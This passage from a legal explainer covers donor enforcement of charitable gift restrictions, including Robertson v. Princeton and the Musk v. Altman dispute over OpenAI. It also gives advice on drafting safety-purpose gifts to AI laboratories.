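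The donor in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005) had a more careful agreement. It gave $1 million in 2000 for a professorship in heart and chest surgery, on terms that set the professor's qualifications and required yearly accounts. If UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to the University of California's San Francisco medical school. The donor sued in 2003, claiming that UCLA had chosen an unqualified person despite objections from the donor and the attorney general. A California appeals court held that the agreement was a contract with a condition attached, which the donor could enforce. The judges added that they would have let the donor sue even if the gift had been a charitable trust. They did not need to settle that point to decide the case, so a charity could still argue that a donor with a looser agreement has no right to sue.

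In 2012 the American Law Institute added the settlor, the person who created the trust, to the list of people who may sue to enforce a charitable trust. The change appears in section 94 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, and the drafters cited society's interest in honoring the reasonable expectations of donors. State courts can adopt or reject the section. The federal judge in *Musk v. Altman* relied on it in January 2026 when she applied California law to Elon Musk's gifts to OpenAI, but a Delaware court wrote in 1979 that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Enforcement of Charitable Gift Restrictions* describes the loosening of the old rule against donor suits as "considerable, but by no means consistent".

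Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, has drafted a model bill on when donors can enforce the purpose of a gift. Georgia, Kansas, Kentucky and Montana have enacted versions of it, and Iowa and North Carolina already had partial laws, according to the group's *Philanthropic Freedom*. Under the Montana Legislature's *SB 134* (2025), a donor can sue 90 days after giving the charity written notice, even if the agreement reserved no right to do so. The law applies to agreements made since 1975, according to Faegre Drinker's *Montana Allows Donor Standing for Endowment Violations*. Bills in Florida, Oklahoma and South Carolina failed in 2026, largely for lack of time, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Privacy and Donor Intent Across the Country*.

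These laws would help few AI safety donors. Neither California nor Delaware has passed one, and Montana's covers only endowments, which are funds that a charity invests for the long term. Montana's law would not cover a gift that a laboratory spends on researchers' salaries within the year.

### How a restriction can change

A charity that finds a restriction unworkable needs permission to depart from it, and a living donor is the easiest person to ask. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a 2006 model statute that every state except Pennsylvania has enacted, lets a donor release or change a restriction in writing. The act replaced the one at issue in *Herzog*, but it still gives donors no right to sue.

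If the donor has died or refuses to agree to a change, the charity can apply to a court and must notify the attorney general. The court can change the purpose of the gift if it has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful, but the new purpose must be consistent with the charitable purposes in the original document. A charity can change the purpose of a small, old fund without going to court, after notifying the attorney general and waiting 60 days. The uniform text limits this to funds under $25,000 that are more than 20 years old.

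Judges had this power long before the act, under a doctrine called cy pres, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Traditionally, a judge had to find that the donor had a wider charitable aim before redirecting the gift, but many states now presume one. The Colorado Court of Appeals (1993) reviewed a case in which the trial judge had let a hospital spend the income from a bequest on health care in general, not only on hospital stays.

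A restriction can trouble a charity for a very long time, even with a court's help. Weisbord and de Borja describe how John Adams gave land to his home town of Quincy, Massachusetts, in 1822 for a stone church and a school that would teach Greek and Latin. The school opened in 1870 and closed in 1907. Over the following century, Quincy went back to court several times to have a girls' school named as the substitute beneficiary and to lease the building to a historical society. In 2007 the girls' school accused the city of investing the trust's money badly, and the courts eventually removed Quincy as trustee.

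A charity cannot escape a restriction just because it finds a better use for the money. In 1986 a California judge refused to let the San Francisco Foundation spend part of Beryl Buck's bequest outside Marin County, even though Marin was one of the richest counties in the country and the sale of an oil company had made the bequest worth many times more than when she died. An AI nonprofit that accepted money on the condition that it publish all its research might later conclude that publishing had become dangerous. It would have a better argument than the foundation did, but it would still have to persuade the donor or a judge before it stopped publishing.

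### Robertson v. Princeton

The best-known American dispute over a donor's purpose cost the two sides more than $80 million and ended without a ruling. In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P grocery fortune, gave $35 million to create the Robertson Foundation, which would pay for the graduate program of Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School. According to Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008), the foundation's charter described the school as a place to prepare for "careers in government service", with particular emphasis on international affairs. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Interpretations of Robertson Gift Agreement Differ* (2007) quotes a broader objective from the charter, "to strengthen the government of the United States". Tax law required the university to control a foundation of this kind, so Princeton appointed four of the seven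 board members and the family appointed three.

Marie's husband, Charles Robertson, a Princeton graduate, chaired the board until shortly before he died in 1981. Their son William and other relatives sued in July 2002. They claimed that Princeton had neglected training for federal service and had spent at least $207 million of the foundation's money for other purposes, as reported in *University seeking to keep Robertson suit evidence confidential* (2006). They also opposed hiring Princeton's investment company to manage the endowment, and wanted to move the money to another institution. Princeton's president, Shirley Tilghman, thought that the arrangement had worked while Charles could explain his wishes in person, and that William had since reinterpreted them.

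The plaintiffs included the three family members on the board, who were placed much like the minority trustees in *Holt* and so had a firmer basis for suing than the Herzog Foundation. Judge Neil Shuster issued seven pretrial rulings in October 2007. The Capital Research Center's *Princeton v. Robertson Donor Intent Case Will Go To Trial* (2007), written by supporters of the family's cause, counted six of them as victories for the family. But Shuster also found the charter "clear and unambiguous" that the money should go only to Princeton, according to Princeton University's *Selected excerpts posted from preliminary rulings* (2007). He declined to hold the university to the strict standards of trust law and chose the more flexible rules for company directors, as the IU McKinney School of Law's *News Archive* records. The family had reached trial, but to win they would have had to show more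 than that Charles Robertson might have spent the money differently.

By then Princeton had produced almost half a million pages of documents, and the two sides' 16 expert witnesses had written 2,098 pages of reports. Each side spent about $40 million or more before trial, and the university expected a trial and appeals to cost each of them another $20 million. The family paid its lawyers through the Banbury Fund, a charitable foundation it controlled. Princeton objected to this and reported that the fund shrank from about $50 million to less than $20 million during the case.

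The two sides settled in December 2008, six weeks before the trial date. Ollwerther, in *Robertson lawsuit settled*, sets out the terms:

- The Robertson Foundation would dissolve, and its assets would go to a restricted fund for the same graduate program, under Princeton's sole control.
- The family's Banbury Fund would get back $40 million in legal costs.
- A new foundation created by the family, to prepare students for government service, would receive $50 million between 2012 and 2018, plus about $10 million in interest.
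- Princeton would recover its own legal costs beyond the $16 million its insurer had paid, an estimated $25 million.

The foundation's assets had passed $900 million in June 2008, before the financial crisis. Princeton assumed they were still worth at least $700 million in December, while the family estimated them at roughly $600 million, according to The Daily Princetonian (2008).

All these payments could come from the foundation's own assets, so Marie Robertson's endowment bore about $65 million of the two sides' legal costs, nearly twice what she gave in 1961, without adjusting for inflation. Princeton's lawyer said the family had never before offered to settle for less than seven times as much. William Robertson called the result "more than a slap on the wrist". The family won money for its own project but gave up its seats on the board, which left only the attorney general to check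 the university's use of the fund. A charter that stated what share of graduates should enter federal service would have given a judge something to measure, but it would also have tied the school to one family's idea of public service in 1961.

### Giving money to an AI laboratory for safety

A donor who wants to hold an AI laboratory to a safety purpose should first check that the recipient is a charity, since most leading developers are not. If it is one, the donor can avoid the worst problems in these cases by getting the laboratory to sign an agreement before any money moves. The agreement should include

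- a purpose that a judge can check, such as testing whether models can help people make biological weapons and publishing the results within 90 days, because "safe AI" could describe most of what a laboratory does;
- yearly accounts, and another charity that will receive the money if the laboratory breaks the terms, as in *L.B. Research*;
- an express right to sue, for the donor and for a named successor, which the Herzog Foundation did not have;
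- a rule on who may agree to change the terms after the donor dies;
- the same restrictions on anything the laboratory makes with the money, such as software or model weights.

Even a well-drafted agreement of this kind mainly controls how the gift is used. If a donor gives $5 million for testing, the laboratory has to spend $5 million on testing, but it could cut its own testing budget by the same amount. It could also release a model that failed the tests, if it built the model with other people's money. The donor could require the laboratory to hand over whatever is left of the gift if it releases such a model, but the loss would be small for a laboratory that expects to earn billions from the model. Paying in installments gives a donor more influence, as Smithers found when he held back almost half of his gift. A donor could also try to attach terms about the laboratory's whole conduct,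 as Musk says he did with OpenAI, but a laboratory with many other funders has little reason to agree to them.

Investors, customers and the public cannot use these rules. Investors get shares for their money and customers get a service, so neither has made a gift. Investors' rights come from their contracts and from company law. Every charity is supposed to benefit the public, but judges regard the public as too large and indefinite a group to have the right to sue. In *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987), a dispute over San Francisco's art museums, the California Court of Appeal limited that right to the attorney general and people with a "special and definite interest", such as a trustee.

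An attorney general could not use trust law to enforce most safety commitments either, because a trust needs property that somebody has set apart for its purpose. A company that publishes a safety framework keeps all its property, as OpenAI did when it pledged computing power to its own research. If a developer instead gave shares to a separate charity for safety testing, the attorney general could make the charity use them for that purpose, without proof that anyone had relied on the developer's promise.

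## What happened when Elon Musk sued OpenAI over the purpose of his donations?

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in 2024, claiming that he had given the money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He had no signed agreement containing those conditions, so he had to prove them from emails and testimony. In May 2026 he lost because he had sued too late, and neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had accepted his conditions.

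### What Musk gave, and what the founders told him

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal district court in Oakland, California, set out the undisputed facts in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. They had already agreed that safety "should be a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. The more guarded charter they filed barred OpenAI from operating for anyone's private gain, but required it only to "seek to" make its technology open source, and only "when applicable".

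Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and paid $12.7 million in office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. The money reached OpenAI indirectly, at first through YC.org, its fiscal sponsor (an established charity that receives donations for a new one still waiting for its tax exemption). Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which owned the money and passed it on when he recommended it.

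Gonzalez Rogers found no contract or gift document that set terms for the donations, apart from a series of emails, according to Courthouse News. At a hearing in February 2025, she asked why anyone would give so much without such a document. Musk's lawyer answered that Musk and Altman had been very close at the time. She replied that it was "just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025).

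In 2017 the founders began to think that building AI as capable as people would take more money than donors would give. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever leaned toward adding a for-profit affiliate. On September 20, 2017, Musk told them by email to go off on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, a board member who worked for Musk. Musk was not against profit in every form, and in February 2018 he suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow".

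Brockman also kept private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained during the lawsuit. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After a meeting on November 6 he wrote that the founders "truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company with social aims. He did not want to say that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. These notes are damaging, but Brockman may have been uneasy about his promises and still undecided about what to do. OpenAI did not announce a for-profit arm until 16 months later.

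Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and agreed to keep donating and advising. He paid just under $10 million more, all for rent. Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a subsidiary whose investors could earn only a capped return. Musk asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in it.

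The cap was looser than it sounded, because the nonprofit would share in the remaining profits only after investors had received more than $250 billion. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. Gonzalez Rogers saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the cap or the transfer.

### From a founding agreement to a charitable trust

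Musk first sued in a San Francisco state court in February 2024, over what he called the Founding Agreement. No document had that name, and his lawyers pieced the agreement together from the founders' emails and OpenAI's charter. They argued that OpenAI had broken either a contract or a promise that Musk had relied on. OpenAI denied that the agreement existed and published emails in which Musk had discussed turning the organization into a business. He withdrew the suit in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court on August 5.

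The federal case grew to include dozens of claims, some against Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers split the case so that the claims about the donations could go first.

| Theory | What Musk had to prove | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding agreement | The founders made a contract with definite terms | He withdrew the state lawsuit in June 2024 |
| Implied contract | The two sides' conduct showed that they had agreed on terms | He gave it up in October 2025 |
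| Fraud | OpenAI's leaders made promises that they did not mean to keep, and he reasonably relied on them | He dropped it in April 2026 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI or its leaders gained at his expense, and it would be unjust for them to keep the gain | It went to trial, and the jury found it too late |
| Breach of charitable trust | He gave the money for a specific charitable purpose, and OpenAI departed from it | It went to trial, and the jury found it too late |

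Musk gave up the implied contract claim because Gonzalez Rogers had ordered him to narrow his claims, and he preferred his unjust enrichment claim. Courts can order a defendant to give back an unjust gain without a contract, so he no longer had to prove what the two sides had agreed. He dropped the fraud claims on April 25, 2026, two days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. After that, he did not have to convince a jury that he had believed promises he admitted doubting.

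The charitable trust claim suited him better because it required neither a bargain nor reliance, but he had to prove that the trust existed.

### The "toss-up" ruling of March 2025

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company during the case. Judges grant these orders sparingly, and normally only to someone who is likely to win. Gonzalez Rogers refused on March 4, 2025, because whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust was a "toss-up", as reported in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). She thought the emails "highly suggestive" and disagreed with OpenAI that there was no evidence its leaders had sought his money on those terms. But she also noted signs that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

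The judge was much firmer that, if there was a trust, an injunction would be in the public interest. It would also not be unfair to OpenAI, she found, since Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, quoted her view that the public suffers "significant and irreparable harm" when its money pays for a nonprofit's conversion. She offered Musk an early trial on this claim.

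Some commentators concerned with AI safety read the ruling as a strong hint that the conversion was wrong, and thought the main doubt was whether Musk was the right person to sue. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, also read it as leaning in Musk's favor, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). A pseudonymous blogger disagreed in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, pointing out that the judge had accepted in a footnote that Musk had standing. The judge doubted whether the trust existed, and everything she wrote about the public interest depended on that. The blogger, who is not a lawyer, had the better reading. A nonprofit that becomes a business may be breaking charity law, but it has broken a trust with a particular donor only if that donor created one.

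### Could a donor with no written agreement go to trial?

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the four remaining claims against it about the donations: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and two kinds of fraud. A judge can grant this only if the important facts are not in real dispute, and must view the evidence in the other side's favor. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused on January 15, 2026. Her decision means that a jury could reasonably have found for Musk, not that he was right.

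OpenAI's first objection was that Musk had no standing. The judge relied on section 94 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, which lets the person who created a charitable trust sue to enforce it. OpenAI argued that California's courts had never adopted that rule. She answered that they had long treated the Restatement as part of the state's trust law and turned to newer editions as they came out, without adopting each provision separately. She applied California law even though OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, because its headquarters, charitable assets and most of its activities were in California. A Delaware court might have been less willing to let a donor sue.

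Her view on standing is persuasive but not final. A federal judge applying state law has to predict what the state's highest court would decide, and the Supreme Court of California has not yet ruled that every donor who creates a charitable trust can enforce it.

OpenAI also argued that the donations were not legally Musk's, because he had given up control of the money to Fidelity, Vanguard and YC.org. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a federal appeals court had turned away a donor who sued his donor-advised fund for charging excessive fees. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because Musk was suing the charity that ended up with the money about the purpose of the gift, and because the funds had followed his advice. She also worried that OpenAI's rule would leave many charitable trusts without a donor who could enforce them, since much American giving passes through intermediaries.

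This part of the ruling could be challenged. If Fidelity owned the money, then arguably Fidelity made the gift and only Fidelity could attach conditions. A donor who uses one of these funds to support an AI laboratory would be safer asking the fund to include the conditions in a grant agreement that the laboratory signs.

The hardest question was whether Musk's purpose was specific enough to create a trust. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one, and OpenAI argued that Musk had only supported its mission. Musk testified that he had given on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury would have to decide whether he had. She rejected the idea that a donor's purpose must add something to the charity's existing mission. She pointed out that the Restatement gives the example of a gift to a hospital for medical research,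 and that research is already part of a research hospital's work.

The comparison helps Musk less than she suggested. A hospital also treats patients and trains doctors, so a gift for research rules out most of what it could do with the money. A gift to OpenAI "for AI that benefits humanity" would have ruled out almost nothing, because OpenAI had no other purpose. If such a gift created a trust, nearly everyone who gave to a single-purpose charity could sue over how it was run. Musk's stronger argument was that his terms did add restrictions. A nonprofit is normally free to own a business or keep its inventions to itself, and he claimed OpenAI had given up that freedom, but he needed good evidence that it had agreed to do so.

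The test sounded stricter by the trial. Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that a gift to a hospital for research "on a particular disease" would create a trust but a gift to the hospital generally would not, according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*. Her example in January had been medical research of any kind.

### Promises made without meaning to keep them

Under California law, a person who makes a promise implies that they intend to keep it. If they have no such intention, the promise is a false statement about their own mind, and it can be fraud. Lawyers call this promissory fraud. The claimant has to prove that the promisor

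- did not mean to keep the promise at the time;
- made it to get the claimant to act;
- succeeded, because the claimant reasonably relied on it;
- caused a loss as a result.

A later change of mind is not fraud, however cynical it looks. This usually makes fraud claims very hard to prove, because few people write down that they are lying. Brockman's notes were unusually good evidence, and Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could read them as showing an intention to deceive.

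Reliance was a bigger problem for Musk. He testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", and he then stopped his quarterly $5 million donations. OpenAI argued that nobody can rely on a promise they think is a trick. Musk answered that Altman and Brockman had reassured him, and that he kept paying the rent until September 2020. The judge left this for the jury too. But most of his money had gone to OpenAI before the reassurances of late 2017, so it's hard to see how they could have induced him to give more than the later rent, about a quarter of the total.

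An AI company could face the same kind of claim if it published a safety commitment that its leaders privately meant to ignore. The claimant would have to get past an early request to dismiss the case without seeing the company's internal messages. The lawsuit would then give them access to those messages, as Musk's gave him access to Brockman's notes. They would still have to prove that they relied on the commitment and lost something as a result, which few outsiders could do.

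### The trial

The trial opened on April 27, 2026, with nine jurors. The jury was only advisory because Musk's claims of breach of trust and unjust enrichment, as he had framed them, were for the judge to decide. Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have overruled the jury, though she had indicated that she would probably follow its verdict. She alone was to decide on any remedy, including the $134 billion or more that Musk wanted the defendants to give up.

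Over 11 days the jurors heard more than 20 witnesses, including all four founders and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Musk's lawyers argued that he had given his $38 million specifically for safe, open-source AI that would benefit humanity and enrich nobody. They said OpenAI betrayed that purpose in January 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion and received a larger share of the profits and valuable rights to the technology. They also pointed to Brockman's stake in OpenAI, worth about $30 billion, and to the company's deals with firms in which Altman and Brockman had invested.

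OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had made ordinary donations with no conditions. They portrayed him as a competitor with his own AI company who had wanted to control OpenAI and sued when it succeeded without him. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake had made it one of the richest charities in the world, worth some $200 billion. If there was a trust, that last argument would not be a complete answer, because the California osteopaths' case established that a charity can't excuse a departure from a donor's purpose by showing that it has done good in some other way.

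Little of the trial concerned a safety commitment in the usual sense. In January Musk had identified his terms as openness and nonprofit status, and neither requires a developer to test a model or withhold one. Openness can conflict with safety, because a developer can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it. The judge barred the AI researcher Stuart Russell from telling the jury that advanced AI might cause human extinction, because she thought that would be prejudicial.

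### Why Musk was too late

Legislatures set deadlines for lawsuits, called statutes of limitations, because evidence fades and people need to rely on the status quo. In California, the deadline is generally two years for an unwritten contract, three for fraud, and four for a written contract. Gonzalez Rogers instructed the jury to apply a three-year deadline to Musk's trust claim and a two-year deadline to his unjust enrichment claim. Under the discovery rule, the period starts only when the claimant knows, or should know, that they have a claim.

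Musk sued on August 5, 2024. His claim for breach of trust was too late if he knew or should have known of it before August 5, 2021.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk demands a commitment to the nonprofit. He later testifies that he began to suspect a swindle that year |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for a for-profit arm |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP |
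| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft", and makes his last payment |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion |
| August 5, 2021 | Cutoff for the trust claim |
| August 5, 2022 | Cutoff for unjust enrichment |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion |
| August 5, 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

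Musk argued that the early steps had not troubled him. In March 2019, Altman had told him that OpenAI LP's investors "should never expect a profit", and the public announcements did not reveal how high the cap was or how much OpenAI had moved out of the nonprofit. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color". In response, the defendants cited Musk's own statements, especially his September 2020 comment about Microsoft. Both sides were in an awkward position, because OpenAI had to argue that Musk should have known by 2021 about a wrong it denied committing, while Musk had to play down conduct he also described as theft.

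MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reported that the verdict form's eight questions began with the time limits. On May 18 the jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that both claims were too late, which under the form's instructions meant skipping the remaining questions. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust failed as a result. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quoted her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. She had ruled the other way in January only because the question then was whether a jury could find for Musk on timing.

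### What the judgment settles

The judgment settles that Musk waited too long to bring these two claims. The jurors didn't have to decide which of the events before the cutoffs started the limitations period. They also never considered whether Musk had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether his attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him. Another donor with similar emails could bring the same claim in time and rely on the January ruling, although no other judge would have to follow it.

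Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Molo planned to ask for permission to appeal before the rest of the case is over, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The rest includes competition claims by Musk and his company xAI, and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. In 2025, Gonzalez Rogers did not expect the full case to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. No Ninth Circuit ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

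Musk's appeal will be difficult because the date by which he should have noticed the alleged wrong is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. He would do better to show that the judge gave the jury the wrong legal test. Even then, he would probably win only another trial, where he would still have to prove the unwritten conditions on his donations. OpenAI could also defend the judgment by arguing again that he never had standing, so the appeal might settle the law on donor standing without addressing OpenAI's founding promises.

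A donor who thinks a charity is betraying its purpose can reasonably be expected to object before others build on the change. By the time Musk sued in August 2024, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and thousands of people had joined the company. Still, it is easy to sympathize with the complaint that such a large question was decided by when he sued, since the public is supposed to benefit from a charity and had no say in the timing.

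### When a promise erodes by steps

When a laboratory abandons a commitment gradually, a donor has to sue early, when the case is weak, or late, when the deadline may have passed. Suppose a foundation gives a laboratory $2 million in 2027 on the understanding that outside experts will test every new model. In 2028 the laboratory starts testing only its largest models. In 2029 it replaces some of the outside experts with its own staff, and in 2032 it stops testing. If the foundation sues in 2033, the laboratory will argue that the time limit for suing began in 2028. If the foundation had sued in 2028, the laboratory would have called the change a minor adjustment, and a judge might have agreed.

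AI developers revise their safety frameworks often, so this pattern is likely. The discovery rule protects a claimant if a developer breaks a commitment secretly, because the limitations period doesn't start until there is some reason for suspicion. It gives little protection against changes that the developer announces. Openly publishing each weaker version of a framework is better than hiding the change, but it also starts the limitations period.

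If a developer owes a report every quarter, each missed report may be a separate breach with its own deadline for suing. The Supreme Court of California took this approach to monthly charges on a leased copier in *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013). A single promise to remain a nonprofit is harder to divide into separate breaches, so Musk's lawyers had to argue that the 2023 deal was different in kind from the earlier ones.

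California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so the deadline that defeated Musk would not have stopped the state from challenging what OpenAI did in 2019. The attorneys general of California and Delaware settled with OpenAI in October 2025, six months before Musk's trial began.

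## What could a court order if a promise were broken?

When a donor breaks a charitable pledge, the remedy is nearly always money, and the main question is how much. When a charity misuses a gift, a judge can also make it follow the donor's purpose, return the money or change its leaders. A broken AI safety commitment is harder to remedy, because damages for a skipped safety test are hard to calculate and judges are wary of running companies.

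### A partly paid pledge

Suppose a donor promises $10 million to an AI safety institute, pays $4 million and then stops. The institute has spent the $4 million. Because it was counting on the rest, it has also made binding commitments to pay another $2 million in salaries and rent.

| If the court finds that the pledge | The donor owes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| binds in full | $6 million | The institute ends up where it would have been if the donor had paid |
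| binds only as far as the institute relied on it | $2 million | The institute ends up no worse off for having believed the promise |
| does not bind | Nothing | The institute keeps the $4 million, which is a completed gift, but has to find the other $2 million itself |

Lawyers call the $6 million the institute's expectation interest and the $2 million its reliance interest. The Restatement also recognizes a restitution interest, which is the value of any benefit the claimant gave the person who broke the promise (Open Casebook, *Remedies*). The institute gave the donor nothing, so its restitution interest is zero.

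The $2 million award depends on the last sentence of section 90(1), which lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires". In comments reprinted in Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, the drafters wrote that full enforcement is often appropriate, but that a judge may instead award only what someone lost by relying on the promise. In their example, a distributor wrongly tells a man that he has the franchise to sell its radios, and the man spends $1,150 preparing to sell them. He recovers the $1,150, but not the profit he would have made on the radios.

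In the leading charity cases, courts have enforced the whole pledge or none of it. Allegheny College won the full $4,000 that Mary Johnston had not paid, and the Maryland charity got nothing. A reliance award, which covers only what the charity lost by relying on the pledge, makes more sense in Maryland than in Iowa. Iowa enforces pledges even when the charity has not relied on them, so under a reliance award a charity there could win its case and get nothing.

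The donor will rarely owe more than the unpaid $6 million. The drafters thought it would seldom be right to make someone who promised a gift pay for further losses if that would cost them more than keeping the promise. If the institute also lost a $3 million matching grant because the donor stopped paying, the institute would normally bear that loss.

A signed grant agreement can lead to a smaller award than a bare pledge. Suppose the institute had promised in return to run a study costing $10 million, and it stops work when the money stops, avoiding $4 million in costs. A court would subtract those costs from the unpaid $6 million, leaving $2 million. The agreement is still better protection, because the institute is much more likely to win with one than with a bare pledge.

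### When a charity misuses a gift

A donor who sues over a misused gift has usually lost nothing personally, since the money was never going to come back. Judges therefore concentrate on the gift. They can order the charity to

- follow the donor's purpose, and put back money that it spent on something else;
- account for what it received and spent, which is often the first step, because a donor cannot usually see where the money went;
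- return the gift, if the donor made it on a condition that has failed;
- replace the people in charge, usually at the attorney general's request.

A refund is usually unavailable if the gift created a charitable trust, because the money has to stay in charity. A refund is the main remedy for a conditional gift, as in *Tennessee Division of the United Daughters of the Confederacy v. Vanderbilt University* (2005). The Daughters, an association of women descended from Confederate soldiers, had raised $50,000 by 1933 for a dormitory at a teachers' college in Nashville. In return, the college agreed to put the words "Confederate Memorial" on the building and give free rooms to women the group nominated. Vanderbilt took over the college and its obligations in 1979. It phased out the free rooms and announced in 2002 that it would drop "Confederate" from the dormitory's name.

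The trial judge allowed the change because he thought the old name made it too hard for Vanderbilt to recruit a racially diverse faculty and student body. Judge Koch, writing for the Tennessee Court of Appeals, reversed that decision and held that Vanderbilt had to either keep the inscription or return the gift. The university argued that keeping the name for nearly seventy years was enough in return for $50,000. Koch answered that the college had accepted the terms for as long as the building stood.

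Koch thought it would be unfair to let Vanderbilt return only $50,000, so he adjusted the sum for consumer prices. He refused to add interest, because Vanderbilt could then have claimed credit for the free rooms and the decades it had displayed the inscription, and nobody could say what the inscription was worth. Facing South's *Confederates in the Dorm* (2005) estimated the adjusted sum at roughly $700,000. Vanderbilt left the inscription up for another 11 years. In 2016 it agreed to pay the Daughters $1.2 million, more than inflation since 2005 would explain, so that it could remove the word "Confederate". According to Vanderbilt University (2016), anonymous donors gave the money for that purpose.

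Drennan calls results like this disasters. The Daughters had paid about a third of the original cost and nothing toward a $2.5 million renovation, and they had enjoyed the name for eighty years. He wants judges to treat naming deals as contracts so that they can fill in a reasonable time limit. But Koch did use contract law to decide how long the condition should last. Drennan's objection is stronger against the refund, since Vanderbilt had to return the whole gift even though it had honored the naming condition for most of the building's life.

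The country singer Garth Brooks got a $500,000 donation back without a written agreement. He gave the money to Integris Canadian Valley Regional Hospital in Yukon, Oklahoma, in 2005. He said its president had agreed to build a women's health center named after his late mother. The hospital argued that the gift was unrestricted and that he had asked for the center only later, the Associated Press (2012) reported. No letter confirmed a deal, and the hospital had neither built the center nor spent the money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Garth Brooks awarded $1 million over donation made in mom's name* (2012).

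In January 2012 a jury ordered the hospital to return the $500,000 and pay another $500,000 in punitive damages, which courts rarely award for a broken contract alone. The jurors had added $150,000 more, but that exceeded a state cap, according to ABA Journal's *Garth Brooks Awarded $1M in Suit Claiming Hospital Broke Donation Deal*. Like Musk, Brooks had no signed terms, but the promise he had to prove was much simpler, since it concerned one building and one name.

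A refund also lets the charity out of its promise. Vanderbilt could change the name by paying $1.2 million, which a rich university can afford. Under the Tennessee formula, OpenAI would have had to return roughly $50 million for Musk's $38 million in donations, a small sum for the company.

### What Musk asked for

In January 2026 Musk's lawyers based his claim on what OpenAI had gained rather than what he had given. According to a later filing by OpenAI (2026), they wanted the OpenAI nonprofit to pay Musk himself more than $100 billion. This was an awkward request from someone who said he was defending a charity. Their expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. For example, if the business were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit owned a quarter of it and Musk deserved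 credit for 60% of that quarter, the formula would give him $75 billion.

Musk changed course on April 7, twenty days before the trial. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, gave up any money for himself and announced that he would seek five orders:

- a permanent injunction holding OpenAI to safety-first development, open research and the broad benefit of humanity;
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the company;
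- the transfer to the charity of the shares and other benefits that the two men had gained from the for-profit business;
- the return to the charity of everyone else's improper gains, including Microsoft's;
- the undoing of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure.

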